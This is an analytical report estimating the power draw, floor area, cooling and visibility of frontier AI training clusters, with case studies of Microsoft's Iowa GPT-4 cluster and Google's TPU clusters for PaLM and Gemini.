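# Power and Physical Footprint of Known Frontier AI Training Clusters

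## What the megawatt and area figures for a cluster measure

Developers train large AI models on clusters, which are thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation) connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once. Most of these accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, though Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a dataset of 500 systems, that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2019 the leading system that needed the most power was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at 13 MW (megawatts, or millions of watts). By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, at about 300 MW.

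A cluster of a few megawatts can sit in a rented hall, but outsiders will soon notice a 300 MW site. Finding the size in between at which training a model requires a noticeable facility means comparing sites, and the published figures for them often measure different things.

### From chip to training run

The H100 is the NVIDIA accelerator that dominated new clusters in 2024. H100s are installed in servers such as NVIDIA's DGX H100, which holds eight of them, two CPUs, 2 terabytes of memory, storage drives and network cards in a case 14 inches high. Servers are mounted in racks, and switches and optical cables join the racks into a cluster. A rack with 32 H100s can consume more than 40 kW, compared with 5 to 10 kW for a rack in a typical data centre, according to *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

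A cluster can spread over several buildings. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that a 100,000-GPU cluster generally means a campus, because in mid-2024 no single building had room for a new deployment of about 150 MW. Cheap optical links between accelerators reach about 50 metres, more expensive ones reach between 500 metres and 2 km, and links for longer distances cost at least ten times as much. Builders therefore group accelerators into fast "islands", often one or more to a building, and join the islands with slower connections.

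The site, or campus, is the land with its buildings, substations and cooling plant, and it may hold one cluster or several. Pilz and colleagues count a system only if it stands on one contiguous campus and can support large-scale training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI data centres. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, whether or not a network joins them. An Epoch AI figure for a site can therefore be larger than the figure for any cluster on it.

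A training run is the single job that produces a model. Its size is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and depends as much on time as on hardware. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would complete about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% of theoretical speed, the rate AI laboratories were then reaching. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would need 1,000 days for that run, or could do one a tenth as large in 100 days. Inferring the size of a cluster from the size of a run therefore requires knowing how long the run lasted.

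A training run also doesn't have to use the whole cluster. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. That ratio is rough because they assumed 40% utilisation throughout and estimated many of the run durations. It is consistent with the caution in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can split a data centre among many jobs and users.

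### Four power figures for one site

Power is the usual measure of a site's size, and one site can have four correct figures, each containing the one before it:

- Chip power is the number of accelerators times their thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power that the manufacturer specifies for the chip. For the H100 this is 700 W; NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists 5,600 W for a board of eight.
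- Server power adds the processors, memory, storage and network cards in the same case. A DGX H100 draws at most 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per accelerator.
- IT power adds the switches, storage servers and management computers that serve the whole cluster.
- Facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, and lighting.

A site needs much more power than its chips do. For NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that servers need 1.53 times the power of their chips, all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility needs 1.4 times the IT power. Multiplied together, these come to 2.44, so the chips account for only about 41% of the site's peak power. One Epoch AI record lists the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power.

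Owners and analysts often don't say what a megawatt figure includes. Pilz and colleagues noticed that some owners reported only the IT load while others included cooling and conversion losses. Sources can also mix measures within a sentence. Patel and Nishball write that a 100,000-H100 cluster needs more than 150 MW of capacity and consumes 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, which averages 181 MW. Probably the 150 MW is IT power and the annual total includes cooling.

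Confusing planned capacity with existing capacity causes even larger errors. IFP cites a campus that Amazon bought next to a nuclear plant. The campus had a 48 MW data centre and room to expand to 960 MW, so both figures are accurate even though one is twenty times the other.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power entering the site reached the computers. IFP puts the average for large data centres at around 2.5 in 2007 and a little over 1.5 in 2024, with Google and Meta near 1.1. Strictly, PUE compares energy use over a period, usually a year. Epoch AI uses "peak PUE" for the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, and expects it to be slightly higher than PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days.

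### Estimating power from a chip count

Most owners publish no power figure, so analysts calculate one from the number of accelerators. Two formulas are in use. Pilz and colleagues go straight to facility power:

> facility power = TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

Pilz and colleagues derived the factor of 2.03, which covers everything between the chip and the full IT load, from the specifications of the DGX H100. Their PUE falls from 1.20 in 2020 to 1.10 in 2025. A US government-commissioned study put specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the national average. Pilz and colleagues estimated the other years by subtracting the same 0.29 from the national average, not by measuring AI sites.

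Epoch AI works in two steps:

> IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
>
> facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Here the peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about the site suggests another value.

An invented cluster of 10,000 H100s shows how the results differ.

| Power figure | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI |
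|---|---|---|
| Chip | 7.0 MW | 7.0 MW |
| Server | no separate figure | 12.75 MW |
| IT | 14.2 MW | 14.5 MW |
| Facility | 15.6 MW (PUE for 2025, 1.10) | 17.4 MW (peak PUE 1.2) or 20.3 MW (peak PUE 1.4) |

The two methods' estimates of IT power differ by 2%. Patel and Nishball get about the same result, 14.0 MW for 10,000 chips, by adding 575 W per accelerator for the rest of the server and about 10% for other equipment. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three calculations use the same 1,275 W per chip from the same kind of server.

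Nearly all of the remaining gap, which is up to 30% at the facility level, comes from the PUE. Pilz and colleagues multiply a peak load by an annual average PUE, which probably understates the power the site must be able to draw. Epoch AI's peak PUE is better for measuring physical footprint, since an owner has to install enough cooling and grid capacity for the year's highest demand. However, its value of 1.4 is uncertain because Epoch AI averaged two outside figures, 1.44 and 1.35, and the 1.44 is an average rather than a peak PUE for data centres above 30 MW.

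The order can reverse for newer hardware. The 2.03 multiplier is for the H100 generation, and Epoch AI's equivalent for GB200 systems is about 1.74. Pilz and colleagues would therefore overstate the IT power of a GB200 cluster by about 16%, and with a PUE of 1.10 their facility figure would exceed Epoch AI's for a hyperscaler. They list the uniform multiplier as a limitation of their method.

It is hard to judge the accuracy of either formula because so few owners disclose figures to check it against. Pilz and colleagues had owner-reported power for only 15% of their systems. Where they could compare the two, calculated and reported values correlated at 0.97. This supports the ranking of systems but does little to rule out bias, since the correlation would be the same if every calculated value were a third too high. Epoch AI's error figure is more useful. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates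 to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so for an estimate of 100 MW, the true value should be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. That range covers all its methods, including estimates from cooling equipment in satellite images, though Epoch AI considers chip counts more reliable when it can get them.

### Peak capacity and average draw

Both formulas give peak capacity, the most power a site could draw with every processor fully busy. Average draw is lower. The Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, lists average power during a benchmark test. For systems where Pilz and colleagues had both figures, the peak was about 1.5 times the average, so a cluster with 15 MW of IT capacity might appear in the ranking at 10 MW.

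Power draw also fluctuates within milliseconds during training, spiking while the accelerators multiply matrices and dipping while they exchange data, according to SemiAnalysis. A Google Cloud chart in the same analysis shows swings of about 15 MW in an AI data centre, compared with 1.5 MW in an ordinary cloud data centre.

Popular comparisons tend to mix peak and average power. Pilz and colleagues equate Colossus with 250,000 American households by dividing the cluster's peak requirement, 312 MW, by a household's average use, 1.23 kW. If Colossus averaged two-thirds of its peak, it would use as much power as about 170,000 households. Peak power is still the figure to use for physical footprint, because engineers size the substation, backup generators and cooling to meet it.

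### H100-equivalents

Clusters use different chips, so the number of accelerators alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 such operations per second. The Abilene record with 206 MW of IT power lists 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second, which works out to about 254,700 H100-equivalents.

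H100-equivalents do not convert into megawatts at a fixed rate. Abilene's figures work out to roughly 810 W of IT power per H100-equivalent, while the hypothetical cluster of actual H100s needs about 1,450 W per chip. A newer site can therefore do the same training run with slightly more than half the power.

### Area and cooling

Area figures are also ambiguous, because they may refer to the floor area of the buildings or the land area of the campus. SemiAnalysis reports that in March 2025 xAI acquired a warehouse of 1 million square feet in Memphis for its second cluster, along with two adjacent sites totalling 100 acres. The warehouse floor is about 23 acres (9 hectares). A source that gives the land area instead will report a figure more than four times as large, though much of that land may be empty or occupied by a substation or cooling plant.

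Neither area is a good guide to power. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, at least twelve times as much as a typical data-centre rack, so clusters with the same floor area can draw very different amounts of power. At 32 chips per rack, the hypothetical cluster's 10,000 H100s would fill a little over 300 racks.

Dense racks also need different cooling. IFP puts the limit of conventional air cooling at 20 to 30 kW per rack, or perhaps 50 kW with extra heat exchangers. Above that, operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. "Liquid-cooled" in an announcement usually refers to this indoor plumbing. The heat must still leave the building, and the equipment that removes it is visible from the street and in satellite images.

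An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that cools water for the building and blows the heat into the outside air. From above it looks like a long box with rows of fans, 24 per chiller at Abilene. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating part of the warm water, which uses less electricity but consumes water. Its fans are fewer and bigger. One Google building in Omaha that Epoch AI analysed has seven towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. An air-cooled condenser has only coils and fans, with the refrigeration machine's compressor elsewhere, and it evaporates no water. Even specialists can confuse these types, as Epoch AI did when it once mistook condensers for cooling towers.

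### When a site is conspicuous

From here on, a site is conspicuous if outsiders could identify it from its power, water use, permits or appearance, whether or not the owner announced it. Announcements are a poor guide because owners choose what to publicize. Pilz and colleagues observe that companies publish promotional posts about some systems but stay vague about the number and size of their largest ones. An unannounced campus with its own substation can be conspicuous from the start of construction, while a famous but modest cluster in an existing building may not be conspicuous at all.

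Each kind of trace has gaps. Backup diesel generators and on-site generation (power produced at or beside the site, usually by gas turbines, instead of drawn from the grid) normally require air quality permits, but local governments vary in what they put online. Water use is harder to find, and Epoch AI has an estimate in only 84 of its 576 dated site records. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard data centre shows no obvious cooling fans from outside, though it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators.

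Identifying a site also doesn't establish what happens inside it. Epoch AI names a user, with varying confidence, for 71 of the 96 data centres it covers. It warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, at 16 to 20 MW, is well below that size.

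## The GPT-4 cluster in Iowa, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in a Microsoft data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, and finished in August 2022. The location is well established because Microsoft's president announced it, but the size of the cluster is much less certain. The best estimate is about 25,000 accelerators and 24 MW of facility power. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 MW are harder to find.

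### Large clusters before GPT-4

Before 2022, governments already ran machines with tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, mainly for scientific work. Summit, the US government machine, had 27,648 V100s, the NVIDIA accelerator two generations before the H100, and a peak facility power of 13 MW in 2019. Pilz and colleagues also list Tianhe-2, an older Chinese system with 48,000 accelerators and a peak facility power of 24 MW, though by 2019 it was too slow to rank among the ten leading systems. Company systems with more than 10,000 accelerators were still rare.

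Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to supply the computing power for its models. In May 2020, it announced the first result, a single supercomputer with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection for each GPU server, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built 'one of the top five most powerful' supercomputers* (2020). Microsoft itself ranked the machine in the top five, but there was no official Top500 ranking to confirm this, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It's Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*.

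The GPUs were probably V100s. NVIDIA only began producing the next model, the A100, in 2020, and V100s made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021 in Pilz and colleagues' data. Even at the A100's 400 W per chip, 10,000 GPUs would have needed less than 10 MW of facility power (10,000 × 400 W × 2.03 × 1.20 = 9.7 MW), which is less than Summit needed. Microsoft designed and deployed the machine in six months, which Data Center Knowledge attributes to the infrastructure and supply chain that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, already had. Six months is too short to build a data centre from bare ground, so an outsider watching for construction would probably have seen nothing that pointed to OpenAI.

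### The evidence for 25,000 A100s

OpenAI has never published the number of chips, the FLOP or the duration of GPT-4's training run. The usual figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which SemiAnalysis published on 10 July 2023. In the free part, Patel and Wong say only that they gathered their information from many sources. The figures are behind a paywall, and most readers saw them in summaries. One summary, published the next day by the investment platform Longport (2023), gave about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on around 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days.

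These numbers are consistent. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 25,000 of them running at that rate for 90 to 100 days would complete between 6.1 and 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A run of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP is 32% to 35% of that. Longport gives a utilisation rate starting at 32%, and SemiAnalysis later reported a similar figure, 35%, for AI laboratories in general.

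That agreement is only weak evidence for the chip count, since anyone who knew three of the numbers could have calculated the fourth. If, for example, Patel and Wong's sources gave them the FLOP and the duration, and they inferred the number of chips, then the count depends on the utilisation they assumed. At the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assume for all training runs, 20,000 to 22,000 A100s would have been enough.

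Online discussions sometimes give 10,000 A100s instead, a figure that may come from the 2020 announcement. A cluster of that size would have needed 225 to 250 days at the same utilisation, so training would have had to start around the turn of 2022. That is possible, but it contradicts the reported duration.

Later sources appear to add little independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also uses 90 to 100 days, and the identical range suggests that it comes from the same article. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* (2026), a database record for a Microsoft campus in Cumming, Iowa, near West Des Moines, mentions a building that reportedly contained roughly 25,000 A100s. The record also cites SemiAnalysis, and it says that OpenAI used those chips to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT,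 but doesn't connect them to GPT-4. OpenAI may well have trained both models on the same machine, one after the other. However, no source independent of SemiAnalysis puts 25,000 A100s in Iowa.

The best available estimate is 25,000, which comes from one research firm and could plausibly be off by a quarter in either direction.

### From 25,000 chips to about 24 MW

The formula that Pilz and colleagues use gives three figures for the cluster:

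> chip power: 25,000 × 400 W = 10 MW
>
> IT power: 10 MW × 2.03 = 20.3 MW
>
> facility power: 20.3 MW × 1.17 = 23.8 MW

The PUE of 1.17 is Pilz and colleagues' estimate for specialised AI data centres in 2022. Using Epoch AI's peak PUE for large cloud companies, 1.2, would raise the last figure only to 24.4 MW. All three steps are proportional to the number of chips, so an error in the chip count causes the same percentage error in the result.

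| Number of A100s | Chip power | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the lower rumour) | 4.0 MW | 8.1 MW | 9.5 MW |
| 18,750 (a quarter fewer) | 7.5 MW | 15.2 MW | 17.8 MW |
| 25,000 | 10.0 MW | 20.3 MW | 23.8 MW |
| 31,250 (a quarter more) | 12.5 MW | 25.4 MW | 29.7 MW |

The power estimate depends about as much on the overhead factor as on the chip count. The factor of 2.03 comes from an H100 server, where the other equipment draws 575 W per accelerator. If the equipment around each 400 W A100 also drew 575 W, the overhead factor would be higher. Adding 10% for the rest of the cluster's equipment, as SemiAnalysis does, would then give 26.8 MW of IT power and about 31 MW of facility power. That is probably too high, because A100 servers were an older generation with slower networking, but 24 MW may be an underestimate even if the chip count is right.

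The evidence is therefore consistent with a peak draw of about 18 to 31 MW. If the 1.5-to-1 ratio of peak to average power from supercomputer benchmarks also held here, the cluster averaged about 16 MW while it trained GPT-4. Both its peak and average power were in the same class as those of Summit and Tianhe-2, and it had slightly fewer accelerators than Summit. It was much faster because its chips were newer and because OpenAI could use all of them on one job for three months.

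### The buildings and their cooling

Microsoft had data centres in West Des Moines, a city of about 70,000 people, long before GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, the company opened its first there in 2012, added two more campuses, and planned to open a fourth and fifth by the end of 2023. By then it had about 300 full-time employees at its Iowa data centres, making it the city's ninth-largest employer. Microsoft (2025) says a building typically supports about 50 employees, which would imply roughly six buildings.

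Microsoft's statements differ on whether the site of the GPT-4 cluster was new construction. Brad Smith, its president, described an advanced data centre that the company had built exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft also says that the physical infrastructure to host a supercomputer in Iowa was already in place when the two companies became partners in 2019. If the cluster was at Project Osmium, the first building may still have been under construction then. From satellite images, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing there to December 2018 and estimates that the first building was operating by January 2021. The accounts mostly fit if Smith meant the new computer and its installation, and the buildings came from an expansion that Microsoft had started before OpenAI was a partner.

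The cluster probably didn't fill a building either. Epoch AI estimates that the first Osmium building has 48 MW of IT power and 8,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the computing power of 25,000 A100s, since an A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. But those chips would have used 20.3 MW, only about 42% of the building's capacity. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's error range, about 34 MW, more than a third of the capacity would have been free for other work. An observer who correctly estimated the building's capacity from its cooling equipment, and assumed the cluster filled it, would have overestimated the cluster's power by about a factor of two.

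Neither Microsoft nor Epoch AI gives the area of any of the Iowa campuses. Microsoft's account mentions 4,500 acres, but this is surrounding land that new roads and utilities opened up for development. City officials put the cost of those works at about $182 million, paid for with the extra property tax from the data centres. They included an 8.5-mile extension of a main road, and Microsoft separately paid for a water tower. The works served the whole group of campuses.

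For most of the year, fans cool the buildings with outside air, and the buildings need no water. When the outside temperature exceeds about 85°F (29.4°C), Microsoft switches to direct evaporative cooling, in which water evaporates into the incoming air and cools it. Microsoft says this happens less than 15% of the time, or fewer than 55 days a year. The water passes through the system two to five times. Some of it evaporates, and the rest usually goes back to the local wastewater plant.

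Epoch AI lists air-cooled chillers, which would need little or no water, at Project Osmium, but Microsoft's October 2025 fact sheet describes all its existing Iowa facilities as evaporatively cooled. The newer buildings might differ from the older ones, but all four were operating when Microsoft published the fact sheet. Microsoft's description is the better guide for the GPT-4 period because the local water utility's records show heavy use in summer. The disagreement also affects the site's power estimates, since Epoch AI based them partly on a model of the cooling equipment.

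### Water use in July 2022

The cluster is best known for its water use. In July 2022, Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons (44 million litres) of water into its Iowa data centres, according to a figure that O'Brien and Fingerhut obtained from the utility, West Des Moines Water Works, for their 2023 Associated Press report, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*. This was about 6% of all the water used in the district, which also supplies the city's residents.

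OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Counting back 90 to 100 days puts the start between late April and early June, so the run included all of July. O'Brien and Fingerhut's report opens with the water OpenAI needed to cool its supercomputer, so a reader could easily conclude that training GPT-4 took 11.5 million gallons a month.

The utility's figure of 11.5 million gallons, however, covers every data centre Microsoft had in the area, including the cluster. Most of them had nothing to do with OpenAI as far as anyone knows, since Microsoft had been building there since 2012 to supply ordinary cloud services. Nobody outside Microsoft can work out the cluster's share without the power draw of each building that month, which the company has not published. A comparison with July 2021 would help a little, but it would mix the effect of the training run with the effects of the weather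 and any other servers Microsoft had added in between.

The 34% in the headline is the rise in Microsoft's worldwide water consumption from 2021 to 2022, to nearly 1.7 billion gallons. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told O'Brien and Fingerhut that most of the growth was due to AI. Iowa can't have contributed much of the increase, which was about 430 million gallons. Four months at the July rate would make up only about a tenth of it, even if all that water were counted as additional consumption. The true share must be smaller because some of the water Microsoft pumps in returns to the treatment plant.

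Water use also depends heavily on the season. The run took place in the hottest months, when the buildings use nearly all of their annual water. If OpenAI had started in October, the 25,000 chips would have used almost none, and the utility's records would show nothing unusual. Those records can therefore reveal a large data centre in summer, but they are a poor way to detect a training run.

In a 2022 document, the utility said that it and the city government would consider further Microsoft data centres only if the company could show that they would significantly reduce peak water use from current levels. Microsoft told O'Brien and Fingerhut that it was working with the utility on this. The utility's concern was the campuses' total demand on hot days. Nothing in the published parts of the document suggests that the utility knew about the supercomputer.

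### When the public learned the location

Microsoft revealed the location in late May 2023, nine months after the training run ended and two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Governing AI*, a speech in Washington published as a podcast, Smith said the model was "literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines", in a data centre that Microsoft had built for the purpose.

Smith added that Microsoft had been very open about this and pointed to information it published in 2020. Microsoft did announce the 10,000-GPU machine that year, but it declined to tell the Associated Press where it was. O'Brien and Fingerhut report that few people in Iowa knew of the connection before Smith's speech. Steve Gaer, who was mayor of West Des Moines when Microsoft arrived, described the company as generous with tax payments and secretive about what it did there.

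Smith's remark also leaves open whether the 2020 machine trained GPT-4. That machine had 10,000 GPUs, probably V100s, so it cannot be the 25,000 A100s reportedly used for GPT-4, although Smith, like O'Brien and Fingerhut, presents the story as continuous from the announcement to the finished model. Microsoft most likely installed a second, larger cluster in Iowa after 2020, or expanded and replaced the first, without announcing it. If so, the public knew about the smaller computer two years before the training run but learned about the larger one only afterwards.

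Pilz and colleagues are more cautious than Smith, recording GPT-4 as "likely" trained on the Iowa supercomputer and citing the Associated Press. Their caution is reasonable about which machine was used, but the state is hardly in doubt. Microsoft, which owns the data centre, named Iowa in public and repeated in its own article that the systems there were instrumental in developing GPT-4.

The campuses were conspicuous by the definition given earlier, but the cluster was not. Anyone could see the buildings, and local officials knew roughly how much water they used. The training run, however, added perhaps 24 MW to a group of sites that already looked like data centres, and no outsider identified it before Microsoft did.

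### Microsoft's Iowa sites in 2025 and 2026

Project Osmium kept growing after GPT-4. Epoch AI reconstructs its expansion as follows.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1 | 48 MW | 8,000 |
| June 2023 | 2 | 95 MW | 41,000 |
| March 2025 | 4 | 190 MW | 156,000 |

Between 2021 and 2025 the site's power grew fourfold and its computing capacity almost twentyfold, because Microsoft filled the newer buildings with NVIDIA H100s and the later B200s. Facility power would be about 228 MW at Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.2. One source for the newest buildings is an announcement by MISO, the regional electricity grid operator, though Epoch AI thinks the announcement's power figure is probably too high. A satellite image from June 2026 showed no notable change since October 2025.

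Microsoft is still building in the area. According to its October 2025 fact sheet, it has about 540 employees there and expects construction of the new data centres to need about 1,660 workers at peak. Epoch AI saw no construction at Osmium that month, so the new buildings must be elsewhere in or around West Des Moines. The total power of all the Iowa campuses is unknown.

In March 2025, Osmium had about three quarters of the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, then the largest site in Epoch AI's data. By May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus campus, had about five times as much as Osmium. Lee calculated in December 2025 that another Microsoft site, Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

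OpenAI has also moved some of its largest runs out of Iowa. Epoch AI attributes GPT-4.5 to a Microsoft cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in Goodyear, Arizona. The same formula, with the 2024 PUE of 1.12, gives 64 to 159 MW of facility power, roughly three to seven times that of the GPT-4 cluster. In 2023, Ren had advised Microsoft to schedule its training in Iowa rather than Arizona, where its data centres consume far more water for the same computing.

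## Google's TPU clusters for PaLM and Gemini, 2021 to 2023

Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. It published the number of chips used to train the model, the hours they ran and the power they drew, which work out to about 2.6 MW. Google did not publish these figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, but it said it had trained the model across several data centres, so the size of the run is a weaker guide to the size of any one facility.

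### PaLM's measured power

Google trained PaLM on the TPU v4, which it installs in pods of 4,096 chips. Each pod fills 64 racks, and a fast dedicated network connects its chips. PaLM used only 3,072 chips in each of two pods, probably because some of a pod's machines are usually out of service. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian et al., 2023), Google's engineering paper on the system, notes that a job of about 3,000 chips is much easier to schedule than one that needs the whole pod.

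*Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, quotes the key numbers from Google's PaLM paper. The run took 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, including some downtime and repeated steps, and Google measured a system power of 378.5 W per chip. System power appears to include the chip's share of its server, so it is closest to IT power, though it may leave out some network equipment. With a PUE of 1.10, which Google reports for its Oklahoma data centre, the main phase comes to:

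> IT power: 6,144 × 378.5 W = 2.33 MW
>
> facility power: 2.33 MW × 1.10 = 2.56 MW

PaLM's training run used about 3.5 GWh over its two phases. The phases would have taken 64 days back to back, but Jouppi and Swing (2023) give 56 days in a conference presentation, so the phases may have overlapped. Even if all 9,216 chips had been running at once, the facility power would have been only 3.8 MW.

PaLM was also a smaller run than GPT-4. Jouppi and colleagues report that it sustained 57.8% of the chips' peak speed over 50 days. Applying that rate to every chip-hour gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This figure is too high because it ignores the downtime, but it is still less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4.

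### What the overhead formula would have given

PaLM offers a rare chance to test the formula behind the GPT-4 estimate (TDP × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE) against a measurement. However, Jouppi and colleagues list the TPU v4's TDP as not available. They report that the chip and its memory drew 170 W on average, and at most 192 W, while running Google's production work. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumes that TPUs average 43% of their TDP during training. Applied to the 170 W average, that would put the TDP at about 395 W.

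| Method | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Google's measurement, 378.5 W per chip | 2.33 MW | 2.56 MW |
| Formula with the highest production draw, 192 W | 2.39 MW | 2.63 MW |
| Formula with an inferred TDP of 395 W | 4.93 MW | 5.42 MW |

The formula's result is within 3% of the measurement when 192 W is used as the TDP, but more than double the measurement when the inferred TDP of 395 W is used. The inferred TDP is probably too high, since no production job drew even half that much power.

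The 3% match is partly luck, since the same formula would overestimate the power used to train LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, by 84%. LaMDA ran on 1,024 chips of the previous generation, the TPU v3. *LaMDA* (2022) gives a system power of 289 W per chip, taken from measurements of another model, and a total of 451 MWh over 57.7 days, an average of about 0.33 MW. The 84% figure is based on the TPU v3's highest production draw, which Jouppi and colleagues put at 262 W. One reason for the overestimate may be that eight TPU v3 chips share a host computer, compared with four TPU v4 chips, so each TPU v3 carries less overhead.

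NVIDIA chips run closer to their TDP than TPUs do. When Jouppi and colleagues measured A100s training BERT, a small language model, the chips averaged 380 W against a TDP of 400 W. A TDP-based formula should therefore be more accurate for the GPT-4 cluster than for Google's, and the 16 MW average estimated for the GPT-4 cluster may be too low.

### Where PaLM ran

PaLM most likely ran at Google's data centre in Mayes County, Oklahoma. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022), a study that also used TPU v4 chips, places its experiments in the same data centre as PaLM and cites Google's estimate of 240.5 tonnes of CO2-equivalent for the PaLM run. Dividing that by the run's 3.5 GWh gives 0.069 kg per kWh, close to the 0.074 that Jouppi and colleagues give for Google's Oklahoma electricity after its renewable energy purchases,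 and far below the 0.475 they give for the world average.

Emissions alone don't show whether PaLM was trained in Oklahoma, because LaMDA's data centre had a similarly low figure of 0.056. But Google Cloud also mentions PaLM when announcing its Oklahoma cluster. *Google Cloud unveils world's largest publicly available ML hub* (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022) discusses PaLM, then immediately describes the clean energy that powers "this research", and then the Oklahoma data centre.

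### The eight-pod hub in Oklahoma

Google announced that cluster on 11 May 2022 as a service that cloud customers could rent. It had eight pods, or 32,768 chips according to Data Center Dynamics, and a combined peak of 9 exaflops (9 × 10^18 operations per second). By the estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI was starting its training run at about this time on a cluster with a slightly lower 16-bit peak of 7.8 exaflops.

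The announcement doesn't give the hub's power. At PaLM's 378.5 W per chip, the hub would have averaged 12.4 MW of IT power and 13.6 MW of facility power. Scaling by the ratio of the chip's highest draw to its average draw gives a peak of about 15 MW.

PaLM's 6,144 chips would be 19% of the hub. Its share of the whole site was probably smaller, because the hub's eight pods were for customers and PaLM was an internal project. If PaLM's two pods were separate from those eight, the site had at least ten pods and PaLM used at most 15% of the chips. The rest would have run other jobs, many of them small. Jouppi and colleagues report that on a sample day in November 2022, only about 8% of the jobs on Google's TPU v4 pods used 2,048 chips or more, and 29% used fewer than 64.

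Each rack of 64 chips draws about 24 kW at the power per chip of PaLM's training run. This is near the limit of conventional air cooling, and Google pipes liquid to the chips. Google doesn't describe how the Oklahoma buildings get rid of the heat. The area of the site is unknown.

The buildings were probably not new, because the PUE of 1.10 is an average over the previous twelve months, so the data centre had been operating for at least a year. Installing the pods would have been hard to notice from outside, since each rack can be used as soon as it is in place and eight pods take up only 512 racks. Google's overall size made them even harder to notice. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that Google used 12.2 TWh of electricity in 2019, an average of about 1,400 MW, and PaLM would have added less than 0.2% to that while it ran.

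A new building wouldn't have told an observer much either, since Google planned to invest $9.5 billion in American data centres and offices. The Next Platform reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, mentioned these plans when he presented the hub. Nothing about the 13.6 MW hub's power or appearance would have distinguished it from the company's other computing, so an observer could have found it only because Google announced it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Pryor (North) site, in the same county, grew from 18,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025 to 310,000 in May 2026.

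### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google says in its *Gemini* technical report (2023) that it trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family, on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips "across multiple datacenters". It describes the run as a significant increase in scale over PaLM-2, its previous flagship, and says it joined whole pods in different data centres over its own network. It kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares. The report doesn't give the number of pods or data centres, their locations, or the length of the run.

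The run's power and FLOP cannot be calculated without a chip count, so the table shows what different numbers of pods would imply. It assumes PaLM's measured power per chip, a 100-day run at 40% of peak speed, and an even split between two sites, the fewest that "multiple" allows.

| Pods | Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Average facility power, all sites | Average facility power, each of two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
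| 4 | 16,384 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.8 MW | 3.4 MW |
| 8 | 32,768 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 13.6 MW | 6.8 MW |
| 16 | 65,536 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 27.3 MW | 13.6 MW |
| 24 | 98,304 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 40.9 MW | 20.5 MW |

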